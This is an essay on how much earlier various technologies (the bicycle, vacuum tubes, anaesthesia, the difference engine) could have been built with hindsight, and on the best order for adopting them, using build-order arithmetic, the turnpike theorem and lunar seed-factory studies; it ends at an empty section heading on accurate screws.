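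Platinum may be a firmer limit. Early bulb makers used it to carry the current through the glass because it expands with heat at nearly the same rate as glass, so the seal doesn't crack. European chemists learned to work platinum well only in the late eighteenth century. By this rough estimate, an agent could have built vacuum tubes around 1800, about a hundred years early, or sooner if another metal would have made a tight enough seal.

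The last link has better evidence. In *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, an essay on his history of technology blog The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford argues that the computer could not have existed before the amplifying tube of 1907. People badly wanted faster calculation, and several had tried to provide it. The Harvard Mark I, which used magnetic relays, was probably not much faster than a person with a mechanical calculator. ENIAC, the electronic machine of 1945, multiplied over 2,000 times faster. Crawford is less sure that the tubes of 1907 were reliable enough to use by the thousand. The gap is 38 years if they were, and smaller otherwise.

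Crawford's argument depends on counting only practical machines. He treats an invention that is too weak, costly or unreliable to use as a mere demonstration, so he does not count Hero's ancient steam toy as a steam engine. This is usually the right standard for a hindsight agent, because a device that nobody can use changes little. But it makes every earliest feasible date depend on a judgement about how well an invention must work to count as practical.

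### Ideas behind their time

The economist Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-author at Marginal Revolution, calls ideas that people could have had much earlier "ideas behind their time". His examples from 2010 include experimental economics and the randomised clinical trial, which needs patients, a coin to decide who gets the treatment, and careful records. The blog Isegoria calls such ideas "time-traveler technologies", because a time traveller could introduce them without first building dozens of other inventions. Its example is de Camp's archaeologist, who brings Arabic numerals and double-entry bookkeeping to sixth-century Rome.

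A list of striking examples cannot show how common late inventions are. People ask why nobody flew a hot-air balloon before 1783, but they take for granted the rare things that somebody built almost as soon as it was possible, as *Why weren't hot air balloons invented sooner?* points out. The engineer Brian Potter tried to avoid this bias by using Claude, a language model, to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Most could not have come much earlier, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). The aeroplane needed an engine with enough power for its weight, which existed from about 1880. That makes powered flight feasible by the late 1880s, around 15 years before the Wright brothers flew. The turbojet first appeared in 1937, although its components were known in the 1920s, according to Neatorama's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026).

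A language model estimated these dates from what people have written about each invention. It would probably date an invention too early if nobody had recorded a difficulty in making it. The exceptions are still worth a closer look. By the model's dates, the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning came fairly late.

René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a roll of paper, and he soon replaced it with a wooden tube that an ancient carpenter could have made. But a doctor gains little from the tube without knowing which chest sounds go with which disease. Laennec worked this out by listening to patients and then examining the bodies of those who died. An agent would have to bring that knowledge as well and teach doctors to recognise the sounds.

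Anaesthesia is a stronger case, because the benefit is obvious at the first operation. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū used it in 1804, some four decades before surgeons in the West. He gave his patients a drink made from plants, so he did not even need ether. Canning did not require a theory of why food spoils. Nicolas Appert was sealing food in glass bottles and heating them in boiling water half a century before Louis Pasteur provided one. Reinforced concrete looks less promising. The Romans had concrete and iron, but they smelted iron in small batches, and few builders could have afforded to put tonnes of it in a wall.

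Two of the simplest cases come from cloth-making. In 1733 John Kay's flying shuttle added some wood and string to a loom that weavers had used for thousands of years. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which pulls the seeds from cotton, was a wooden box with a wire mesh and a toothed drum, and plantation owners made copies by hand. Crawford finds such cases more surprising than the wheeled suitcase, because the benefit to a major industry was easy to predict. The cotton gin's late arrival is a little less surprising, however, because Indian growers had long used rollers to clean long-fibred cotton, and heavy demand for the short-fibred kind that Whitney's machine could handle was recent.

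The mechanical reaper faced a different obstacle. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at one between 1786 and 1831, so they clearly had the idea, and an agent could have helped them only with a better design or better parts. The number of failed attempts is therefore a useful clue to whether an invention was held back by a lack of knowledge, but it doesn't help with inventions that people did not pursue because they saw no market for them.

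Some delay is also normal. Crawford would not be surprised by a decade or more between a key enabling technology and a product on sale, or by two or three decades if the enabler was a scientific discovery. Information has to spread, and inventors need time to experiment and raise money. An agent could save much of the time spent on experiments, but less of the time needed to spread information and raise money.

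### The bicycle

Crawford's best-known case is the bicycle, which arrived late although it seems to need no science or brilliant insight. Crawford (2019) considers the usual explanations and rejects bad roads as the main one, since people rode early models on dirt roads and pavements, and the roads improved only after cycling became common. Competition from horses doesn't explain the delay either, because a bicycle cost less to buy and far less to keep.

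Inventors spent centuries trying to build a carriage that people could power themselves, when a two-wheeled machine would have worked better. The Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a four-wheeled carriage driven by a loop of rope in the early 1400s. One built in 1774 reached six miles an hour, but such machines were probably too heavy to be practical. Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, also began with four wheels, but in 1817 he tried two wheels in line and pushed himself along with his feet. He covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage, according to IEEE Spectrum.

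Pedals were in use by the 1860s, fixed directly to the front wheel. One turn of the pedals gave one turn of the wheel, so the only way to go faster was to make the wheel bigger. This led to the penny-farthing around 1870, which threw its rider over the front if it stopped suddenly. John Starley's successful chain-driven model followed in 1885, and John Dunlop's air-filled tyre in 1888.

An agent could have explained the modern bicycle's design at once, with its two wheels in line, pedals, and a chain to the back wheel, but the materials would have been harder to supply. Crawford suspects that air-filled tyres were crucial, since riders had put up with the penny-farthing partly because its large wheel softened the bumps. Vulcanised rubber, which stays firm in heat and flexible in cold, dates from 1839. He also thinks that a light, cheap chain probably needed advanced metalworking. If the tyres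 were essential, knowledge alone could have brought the modern bicycle forward by at most 49 years, and by less if suitable chains became possible later than vulcanised rubber.

Drais's machine seems to have a much longer gap. Crawford first described it as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies. The writer Nick Szabo then pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer and might have been essential to reduce friction. Crawford now says that anyone who claims an invention could have come much earlier must examine every part, material and manufacturing process. Building a replica with an ordinary cart's plain greased bearings would be a cheap way to test how much the brass ball bearings mattered.

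### Babbage's Difference Engine

Engineers have carried out this kind of test on a more complicated machine. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine No. 2 between 1847 and 1849 to calculate and print mathematical tables. The design relied on a property of polynomials: taking the differences between successive values, then the differences between those differences, and so on, eventually gives a constant. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences rise by 2 each time, so a machine that can only add can continue the table.

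Nobody built the engine in Babbage's lifetime, and people later disagreed about whether Victorian workshops could have made the parts accurately enough. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section, with about 4,000 parts, from his drawings, and it worked. The builders used modern machine tools but kept to the precision Babbage's contemporaries could achieve and chose materials like those of the period. They also had to correct some mistakes in the drawings.

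This is good evidence that the precision of the 1840s was enough. It does not show when precision first became enough, although the failure of Pascal's and Leibniz's craftsmen suggests that it was well after 1700. The museum also did not test what the work would have cost at the time. Modern tools make near-identical wheels quickly, but a Victorian workshop would have needed far more labour for each one. Organising such a project was a separate problem, and Babbage had already failed at it once. The British government spent about £17,000 on his first difference engine, and he quarrelled with his engineer, Joseph Clement, before they had finished more than a fragment.

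A Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, completed a smaller difference engine in 1853, so workshops of the period could finish a machine of this type. Neither result is much evidence about whether anyone could then have built the Analytical Engine, Babbage's far larger design for a general-purpose computer. Crawford thinks that nobody could have done so with the technology of the day.

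### How often several people invent the same thing

If inventions usually appear soon after they become possible, several people should often reach the same one independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas found 148 such cases and concluded, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place. Merton agreed but added a condition. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he called discoveries "virtually inevitable" when the knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are also paying attention to the problem.

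A list of inventions that were made independently more than once can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the inventions that only one person made. To estimate the rate, Potter examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* and found some form of independent effort for 105 of them (55 percent). For 72 of these (38 percent of the whole sample), more than one effort succeeded or came close.

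In the other 33 cases, the rival had only described a workable idea or had tried and failed. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented a kind of transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs made one, but he almost certainly could not have built it with the materials of the time. An agent could have taught Lilienfeld little about the basic idea and would have needed to bring purer materials instead. The 85 inventions with no rival effort are better places to look for a gap in knowledge, although some probably had rivals whom nobody recorded.

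The rate is much lower for ordinary research. The economist Clancy reviewed several estimates in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5 percent over a whole project. Two or more teams had independently worked on 2.9 percent of the proteins in a database of molecular structures. Official disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of American patent applications.

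Clancy turns these figures into a waiting time. If the chance that somebody makes a given discovery is *h* each year, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years is (1 − *h*)²⁰. At 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody makes it is between 54 and 67 percent. At 10 percent, which Clancy suggests might apply to an important idea, it is 12 percent. If the rate is constant, the average wait is 1/*h*, or 33 to 50 years for an ordinary idea and 10 for an important one. Real rates vary as knowledge and interest grow, so these figures are only a guide.

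Some evidence suggests that research communities do miss things for this long. During the First World War, citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides' papers grew steadily less alike. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had been stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied in depth. Clancy concludes that the trunk of human knowledge is robust but the branches and twigs are not, and that the fragile discoveries are those whose importance became clear only afterwards. An agent with hindsight would gain most from these, because it would know which neglected ideas were worth pursuing.

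Critics object that the older lists count near-misses as the same invention. Ogburn and Thomas credit the pendulum clock to three people whose dates run from 1575 to 1656. They credit the flying machine to both the Wrights and Samuel Langley, whose full-sized aeroplane fell into the Potomac River in 1903. Their entry for heredity groups Gregor Mendel's work of 1865 with three rediscoveries in 1900, although the 35-year gap suggests that others were not close to the idea when Mendel had it. Potter's figures have a milder form of the same problem, since he had to judge what counts as a near-success and whether two inventions were independent.

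When several people invent something at about the same time, that doesn't prove the gap was short, either. Ogburn and Thomas list five people who used ether as an anaesthetic between 1842 and 1846, centuries after chemists first made it. In 1866 and 1867, several inventors claimed the self-exciting dynamo, a generator that feeds some of its own current back into its electromagnets. It needed little that generator makers didn't already have in the 1830s. The recent change in both cases was probably in interest, demand or shared knowledge, and an agent might have supplied at least the knowledge much sooner.

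### One route among several

Fortier-Dubois's Historical Tech Tree, described in Asterisk, tries to map the whole network, though he calls it only a start. When he wrote about it, it had over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections, most of them taken from Wikipedia. That is about 1.1 connections per technology, far too few to cover everything that an engine or a lamp needs.

The connections also mix prerequisites with improvements and inspirations, according to the project description quoted in beSpacific's *Historical tech tree*. One path runs from Samuel Colt's revolver to an astronomer's "photographic revolver" of 1874, then to a gun-shaped camera and finally to Thomas Edison's film camera. The astronomer borrowed the idea for a mechanism from the revolver, but a film camera contains no revolver. Reading that path as a chain of prerequisites would wrongly imply that cinema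 could not have come before Colt's revolver. An invention's date also depends on which milestone is chosen. Fortier-Dubois notes that the light-emitting diode could be dated to 1927, when Oleg Losev made one work, or to 1968, when Hewlett-Packard sold practical displays.

Even a complete and accurate record would show only the routes that people took. An invention becomes feasible as soon as all the prerequisites for any one route exist. Since an untried route could have opened earlier than the recorded ones, a network drawn from history tends to make inventions look feasible later than they were. Overlooking a necessary part, such as the bearings in Drais's bicycle, has the opposite effect and makes an invention look feasible too early.

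Iron, which strategy games usually put after bronze, is a good example. Posters in *The tech tree of reality* pointed out that a smith can begin with a stone hammer, a stone anvil and wooden tongs, which char but last long enough to make iron tongs. One of them thought Old Kingdom Egyptians, who already smelted copper, could have smelted iron if someone had shown them how. China was casting iron from blast furnaces by about 500 BC, but for well over a thousand years after that, European smiths used small furnaces that didn't melt the metal. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects surprising differences of this kind between premodern societies and argues that the technology tree has more viable branches than people assume.

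It is harder to say whether this holds for modern technology, because industrial countries copied one another so quickly that they left few independent routes to compare. One forum poster asked whether a society could have reached microelectronics through optics and photography without ever finding an easy way to make steel, and nobody knows. An agent with only one lifetime would have good reason to follow the recorded route in such cases, since it is the only one known to work.

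## The order of steps: build orders and the best path of adoption

An agent who knows a workable route to a technology still has to decide what to build first, because the host society has a limited number of smiths, carpenters and labourers. In strategy games, a build order is the sequence in which a player acquires technologies and productive capacity, and good players spend years learning build orders.

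The problem starts with a list of projects, each requiring some number of worker-years. Some projects are prerequisites for others, and these links form the network described earlier. Some also raise capacity, the number of worker-years the society can put into projects each year. The agent wants to reach a goal, such as a working steam engine, as quickly as possible.

With unlimited workers, the time a project takes would depend only on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. If a furnace takes two years to build and dry, however many masons help, and an engine needs the furnace and takes another year, the engine cannot be ready in under three years. A shortage of workers can make the project take longer. If the furnace and engine together need 70 worker-years and the society can spare only 10 workers, they take seven years.

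A project that raises capacity speeds up every later project that is short of workers, including others that raise capacity further, so the gains compound. But extra capacity does not shorten a step that takes a fixed time, such as seasoning timber or waiting for a child to grow old enough to work.

### A worked example

Suppose the society starts with a capacity of 10 worker-years a year. Printing takes 20 worker-years and multiplies capacity by 1.5. A furnace takes 40 worker-years and doubles capacity. The agent wants an engine, which needs the furnace but not printing. The whole society works on one project at a time, and each gain in capacity arrives as soon as the project is complete. The table shows how many years each step takes.

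| Engine's cost | Order | Printing | Furnace | Engine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Furnace, engine | – | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 30 | Printing, furnace, engine | 2 | 2.67 | 1 | 5.67 |
| 120 | Furnace, engine | – | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 120 | Furnace, printing, engine | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 120 | Printing, furnace, engine | 2 | 2.67 | 4 | 8.67 |

Going straight for the furnace is slightly faster if the engine takes few resources to build, but if it takes many, developing printing first saves more than a year, even though the engine doesn't require printing.

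A short calculation shows when a detour like this is worth taking. Let *c* be the cost of the detour, *m* its multiplier and *K* the present capacity, and suppose the rest of the plan would take *T* years without it. The detour takes *c*/*K* years and then divides *T* by *m*, so it saves time if

*c*/*K* + *T*/*m* < *T*, or *K* × *T* > *c*/(1 − 1/*m*).

For printing, the right-hand side is 20/(1 − 1/1.5) = 60. With the cheap engine, the plan without printing takes 5.5 years, and 10 × 5.5 = 55 is less than 60, so the agent should leave printing out. With the expensive engine, that plan takes 10 years, and 10 × 10 = 100 is more than 60, so the agent should include printing. The plans with and without printing take equally long when the engine costs 40.

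The same expression settles the order of two multipliers. If the agent does *a* before *b*, the pair takes *c*ₐ/*K* + *c*ᵦ/(*K* × *m*ₐ) years. The reverse order takes *c*ᵦ/*K* + *c*ₐ/(*K* × *m*ᵦ) years. Capacity afterwards is the same in both cases, so only these times matter, and *a* should come first if

*c*ₐ/(1 − 1/*m*ₐ) < *c*ᵦ/(1 − 1/*m*ᵦ).

Printing has a score of 60 and the furnace has a score of 40/(1 − 1/2) = 80, so printing goes first. The rule applies only when the agent can take the steps in either order. If the press needed iron from the furnace, the furnace would have to come first regardless of the scores.

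*Cookie Clicker* (Demaine, Ito and colleagues, 2018) studies a closely related problem, an online game in which players spend cookies on items that produce more cookies. An item that costs *y* and adds *x* to a production rate of *G* has an efficiency score of *y*/*x* + *y*/*G*, and the player should buy the item with the lower score first. Multiplying this score by *G* gives the rule above. But because the gains add instead of multiplying, the best purchase changes as the player gets richer. Suppose there are two items at fixed prices, and the more expensive one yields more per cookie spent. If the goal is distant enough, the player should buy the cheaper item repeatedly and then switch permanently to the more expensive one. Similarly, a poor society might begin with hand tools and move to water mills once it is rich enough to build them.

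Compounding also means that the time needed to reach a goal grows more slowly than the goal itself. With only one item to buy, at a fixed price, the best plan takes about (*y*/*x*) × (ln(*M*/*y*) + 1) seconds to collect *M* cookies. Making the goal ten times larger adds only about 2.3 × *y*/*x* seconds. If a workshop repaid its cost in four years, a goal ten times as expensive would take about nine years longer.

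Several versions of the problem are NP-hard when there are many items, so no known method finds the best order quickly in every large case. But Demaine and colleagues also proved that simply making the best-looking purchase at each step comes close to the optimum when the goal is far enough away. An agent with a distant goal may not lose much by choosing steps this way.

### Late gains, doubtful gains and scarce skills

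A project's gains seldom arrive as soon as it is complete. If the benefit of printing came *d* years late, the printing-first plan for the expensive engine would take 8.67 + *d*/3 years, for delays of up to four years. With a four-year delay the total is 10 years, and printing first no longer saves any time. In Japan, about 20 years passed between the first English dictionary and the rise in manufactured exports.

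The agent may also be wrong about the multiplier. If hardly anyone in the kingdom can read, the press may not raise capacity, and the plan would then take 12 years. Printing first is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. Knowing what printing did for Europe after 1450 helps less than it seems to, because the agent doesn't know whether printing will have the same effect in this kingdom.

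The example also treats workers as interchangeable. If goldsmiths make the type while masons build the furnace, both projects can go ahead together and their order hardly matters. But if both depend on the only three people in the kingdom who can cast metal accurately, progress is limited by how much those three can do, however many labourers are available. The best first project might then be to have them train apprentices.

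### How programs find build orders

Programmers have tackled a version of the problem in which many projects run at once. In the war game StarCraft, players gather minerals and gas, spend them on workers, buildings and soldiers, and must have certain buildings before they can make others. Churchill and Buro's *Build Order Optimization in StarCraft* describes a program that works out fast build orders while the game is running.

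They define each action by its duration and by what it requires, borrows, consumes and produces. Making a dragoon, a type of soldier, requires a building called a cybernetics core, borrows another called a gateway for 25 seconds, and consumes 125 minerals and 50 units of gas. The distinction is useful outside the game too. Making a ploughshare requires an anvil, borrows the forge until the work is done, and consumes charcoal.

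The program finds one complete order and then explores others step by step. It abandons a partial order once the time used so far, plus a minimum for the time remaining, is no better than the best total already found. That minimum is either the combined duration of the prerequisites that the player still has to build one after another (the critical path) or the time needed to gather the resources that the goal will consume, whichever is longer. The program also starts every action as soon as possible, since saving up resources can't shorten the plan.

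Churchill and Buro took 520 openings from 100 recorded games by professionals and other strong tournament players. For each opening, they gave the program a list of what the player had made and had it look for a faster way to make the same things. For openings of up to about four minutes, at least 90 percent of the program's orders were as fast as the player's or faster. For openings of between four and eight minutes, three-quarters of its orders took at most 4 percent longer than the player's. Churchill and Buro acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the players, because some of them may have changed their minds partway through.

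The professionals had come close to the best orders through practice, but some had played for over ten years and could repeat the same opening as often as they liked, whereas a hindsight agent gets one attempt. The agent also has to choose its own goal, a problem Churchill and Buro deliberately left out. According to *Using genetic algorithms to find Starcraft 2 build orders* (2010), fixed orders generally cover only the very early game, because players must react once they have scouted the enemy. An agent would similarly have to change its plan after a war or a failed harvest.

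### The turnpike theorem

An economy has many kinds of capital, such as tools, livestock and stocks of iron, and it grows fastest with a particular mix of them. In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow argued that a planner with a distant goal should move quickly to something near this mix, stay close to it for most of the period, and only near the end turn towards the mix actually wanted. They compared the path of fastest growth to a turnpike, a toll motorway that is worth a detour on a long journey but not on a short one. Economists later proved the result for several kinds of model.

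Suppose a shipyard's tools can make either ships or more tools, and the stock of tools grows at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year when they make only tools. An agent who wants as many ships as possible by a deadline should make only tools until 10 years before the deadline, then only ships. In general, the switch comes 1/*g* years before the end, where *g* is the growth rate. With 30 years available, the agent would spend 20 of them on tools and finish with about two and a half times as many ships as a yard that had built ships throughout. With 100 years, it would still spend only the last 10 on ships. With less than 10 years, it should start on ships at once, just as the agent with a cheap engine should leave out printing.

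The theorem assumes a planner who controls the economy. In the 1960s Jinkichi Tsukui applied it to figures for Japanese industry, and the government used his model for planning. Few earlier rulers had such figures or that much control. A king might also refuse to wait 20 years for his first ship. And a hindsight agent would have to keep revising its plan, because each technique it adds may change the mix that grows fastest.

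### Seed factories

Engineers who want to start an industry on the Moon face much the same problem as a hindsight agent. They know how to make almost everything but would have very little there to make it with. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, describes an automatic "seed" factory that would build copies of itself from lunar soil.

The seed factory in Freitas and Zachary (1981) weighs 100 tonnes and covers a disc 120 metres across. It includes 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots, a 22-tonne canopy of solar cells, and between 15 and 76 tonnes of chemical plant, a wide range that reflects how rough the design was. The seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year, enough for a second factory. This rate was largely an assumption, since Freitas and Zachary picked both the mass and the one-year copying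 time as trial values.

The NASA team thought the factory should probably grow until its capacity matched demand and only then switch to making useful products. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), an earlier NASA working group calculated that a 100-tonne factory of fixed size would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, while one that copied itself would need less than 20.

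Growth also depends on how the factories share the work of building new ones. If each builds its own copy, their number doubles every year, and after ten working years (20 calendar years) there are 512 of them, producing 51,200 tonnes a year. If all the existing factories build the next one together, it is finished sooner and can start helping sooner. NASA's table gives 12,367 factories and 1,236,700 tonnes a year for this method, 24 times as much. That figure is too high, because in the formula behind it the first factory finishes the second in six months instead of a year. Correcting the error leaves about 4,550 factories, still nine times as many as when each works alone. A hindsight agent with several workshops should likewise have them finish one lathe together before starting a second, as long as the extra workers don't get in each other's way.

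A factory can copy itself completely only if it can make every part it contains. Engineers call this closure. Studies before NASA's had estimated that space factories could make 90 to 96 percent of what they needed. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as electronics, precision instruments and ball bearings. By NASA's estimate, a factory could obtain over 90 percent of its materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. Obtaining all of them would take 45 kilograms of soil for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. An agent in the past could not import vitamin parts, so it should favour machines made from a few common materials, even if they work less well.

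NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund the plan, and the 100-tonne seed was never built. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; work first published in 2013) proposed starting with much less. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and cannot copy itself. Instead, it makes a larger but cruder set, which makes a better one, and so on for six generations at two-year intervals. The table gives the main steps, with an extra half-step in which the second generation's equipment gains new abilities.

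| Generation | Mass compared with the original design | Electronics made on the Moon | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | Machines sent from Earth |
| 2 | 2.5 times | None | More output, from crude alloys |
| 2.5 | 2.5 times | Simple components | Plastics and rubber |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 90% | Circuit boards |
| 4 | 1 | 95% | Machines for making chips |
| 5 | 1 | 99% | Computer chips |
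| 6 | 1 | 100% | Everything else |

In the slower version of the plan, a total of 12 tonnes sent from Earth grows into 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots on the Moon. In the faster version, 41 tonnes grows into as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. The 250-fold difference in equipment is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that relies on compounding. The results are also sensitive to the speed of the 3D printers. Metzger and colleagues assumed half a kilogram an hour, but the commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15, and at the lower speed each generation might take up to ten years instead of two.

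Metzger and colleagues also want the first robots to start with older technology, making something like eighteenth-century machines and then working up through nineteenth- and twentieth-century technology within a few decades. They expect this to be faster than it was on Earth because people already have most of the knowledge, and because Earth can supply robots and electronics until they can be made on the Moon. A hindsight agent would have the knowledge but usually no outside source of advanced equipment.

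### Skipping stages and getting stuck

The rule in the worked example is that an intermediate technology is worth building only if something later needs it or if it saves more time than it takes. The penny-farthing meets neither condition, so an agent could skip it. A crude lathe is worth building because a workshop needs it to make a better one.

A society that must make everything itself can skip far fewer stages of technology than one that can use what others make. Many African countries went from few telephones of any kind to widespread mobile phones without first wiring most homes. They could do so because factories elsewhere made the handsets and network equipment, and those factories had not skipped the earlier stages of electronics.

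An early choice can also be hard to undo. In 1895 Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and the next year Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Eastern and western Japan have used different frequencies ever since. When the 2011 tsunami knocked out power stations in the east, the converters between the two systems could carry only about a gigawatt from the west. An agent who knew this history could have prevented the split in 1895, without any extra labour, by advising both cities to use the same frequency.

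An early version of a technology can influence what comes next, but it is sometimes still worth having. When France adopted the electric telegraph in the 1840s, its officials chose an instrument whose needles imitated the arms of Chappe's semaphore, and they changed to the Morse system only in the 1850s. That delay was short compared with the century that an agent would gain by building semaphore towers in 1700.

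### Protection before danger

Safety can also be a reason to prefer one order to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes delaying dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and hastening those that protect people from natural hazards or from other technologies (2019 version, quoted in the summary *Differential technological development*). He first offered the idea as an alternative to slowing all technology down, according to EA Forum's *Differential progress*.

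Suppose a new weapon takes 20 worker-years to develop, the defence against it takes 30, and the society's capacity stays at 10 worker-years per year. Both projects together take five years in either order. If the weapon comes first, the society spends three years without a defence, and a 5 percent risk of disaster each year adds up to a 14 percent chance over that period. Building the defence first avoids this exposure. The choice is harder when the dangerous technology is also useful. If the weapon is an explosive that speeds up mining and multiplies capacity by 1.5, making it first gets both projects done in four years, and the safer order takes a year longer.

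Bostrom argues that trying to steer progress need not be futile even if people will eventually develop every feasible technology, because we may still be able to affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Delaying a dangerous technology by a few years can matter if a defence arrives in the meantime. A hindsight agent would have more influence than most, because at first nobody else would know what it was holding back. But it would lose much of that influence once it had taught people the general principles, since a metalworker who can cast a sound church bell already has much of the skill needed to cast a cannon.

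Attempts to favour defence are very old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours. They also developed defensive methods of warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical. They may have saved some cities, but the state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC.

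Protection can also encourage people to take more risks. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of deep coal mines from 1712, but miners had no good safety lamp until about 1815. Humphry Davy's lamp surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze, so an agent could probably have introduced it before the engine. But mine owners used the lamp to work seams that had been too gassy to enter, and deaths from explosions did not clearly fall. To reduce those deaths, an agent who introduced the lamp early would also have needed to change the owners' behaviour.

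There is also a political objection to an agent deciding in secret what a whole society may learn. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that if free societies produce more technology, and some of it could be catastrophic, Bostrom's reasoning counts against political liberty and in favour of strict control. Such an agent already has much of that control.

### Did history follow a poor order?

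A build order can be poor only in relation to a goal. Pharaohs who put labour into pyramids instead of better ploughs were trying to build tombs, not reach the steam engine, and they succeeded. The claim makes more sense as one about growth, that a different order would have made later societies more productive sooner with the same people and materials.

The flying shuttle supports this. It cost so little and helped such a large industry that it scores very low under the rule above and belongs near the beginning of any good build order. The weavers who went without it for so long were not necessarily bad planners, because the score counts only the cost of making a known device. They would also have had to find the idea, without knowing whether it existed.

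The worked example suggests that leaving out a useful technique can matter more than adopting techniques in the wrong order. Building the furnace before printing adds a third of a year, however much labour the engine takes. Leaving out printing adds over a year if the engine takes 120 worker-years, and 16 years if it takes 1,000. So if history was inefficient, people probably lost more time by going for centuries without productive techniques that needed little labour than by adopting others in the wrong order. Potter's finding that most major inventions could not have come much earlier does not rule this out, because he takes the arrival of each invention's prerequisites as given.

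China provides a rough test of the example. It had cast iron and printed books long before Europe did, with printed books by the ninth century AD. If the example were right, China would have had a large head start on the steam engine, but the first practical one, Newcomen's, appeared in England in 1712. Perhaps printing and cast iron raised capacity less than assumed in the example, or raised it in ways that did not help engine builders. Chinese workshops may also have lacked a reason to build engines, or the knowledge of air pressure on which Newcomen's design relied. An agent could supply that knowledge, but it could not count on printing and a furnace to provide everything else needed to build an engine.

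## How fast tools, capital and skilled labour can grow

Good instructions can shorten the work of starting an industry but can't replace it. Suppose the agent's instructions are complete and everyone believes them. The king wants an ironworks, the treasury will pay for it, and no guild objects. Farmers still have to grow food for the ironworkers, miners have to reach the ore, and somebody has to teach thousands of people trades that did not exist the year before.

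### Food and fuel

A society can spare workers for industry only if its farmers grow enough to feed them. If each farm worker feeds *f* workers, including themselves, the share of workers free for other trades is 1 − 1/*f*. In much of the ancient and medieval world, about four workers in five farmed, so *f* was about 1.25. Raising *f* by a tenth would lift the free share from 20 to 27 percent, enough for over a third more smiths, miners and carpenters. With the tools and crop rotations of eighteenth-century Britain, one farm worker could perhaps support five others. An agent who wants to build engines might therefore do well to spend the first years improving farming, for example by introducing better ploughs and adding clover to crop rotations.

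New crops spread no faster than their seed multiplies. Medieval wheat returned about four grains for each one sown. An agent who arrived with a kilogram of a better variety and replanted every harvest without eating any of it would have about 1,000 tonnes after ten harvests, enough to sow several thousand hectares.

Making iron takes heat as well as ore. A charcoal furnace of the early eighteenth century used the yearly growth of several hectares of woodland for each tonne of iron. Around 1850 Britain made 2.5 million tonnes a year, which at four hectares a tonne would have required 10 million hectares of woodland, over two-fifths of Great Britain. The agent can tell ironmasters to bake coal into coke and smelt with that, as Abraham Darby did in 1709, but people still have to dig the mines, drain them and move the coal. Modern life takes far more energy. An average American uses about 90,000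 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly the output of 14 horses working day and night.

### Flat surfaces without a flat surface to copy

Toolmakers made the first good lathes without parts from better ones, by using methods that make errors visible or cancel them out. Machine tools look like a harder problem because a lathe otherwise copies its own errors into whatever it makes.

Most precise machines need flat surfaces for their parts to slide along. Before the 1830s, toolmakers made these surfaces by planing two metal plates and then grinding them. The Manchester toolmaker Joseph Whitworth wrote that the plates "were never true", in an account included in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*. He coated one plate thinly with colour and rubbed the other over it. The colour marked the high spots, which he scraped down. He repeated this many times, until the two plates touched everywhere.

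But two plates can touch everywhere without being flat, if one is hollow and the other bulges to match. Whitworth therefore fitted a third plate to both. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for how far the middle of each plate bulges. Two plates fit when their bulges cancel, so

*a* + *b* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0,

and the only solution is that all three are zero. The worker also has to turn the plates relative to one another now and then, because three plates with the same twist can fit together in one position. A Royal Society paper of 1912, *The testing of plane surfaces*, describes working three plates together as the only way to originate a true plane.

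Whitworth had trained in London under Henry Maudslay, who was already matching plates in threes before Whitworth did, according to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, Maudslay's surfaces were accurate to a thousandth of an inch, and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter. The method did not require a better machine than the one it improved. A medieval smith with three bronze plates, a hard scraper and soot in oil could have started on the day the agent explained it.

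### Accurate screws from inaccurate ones

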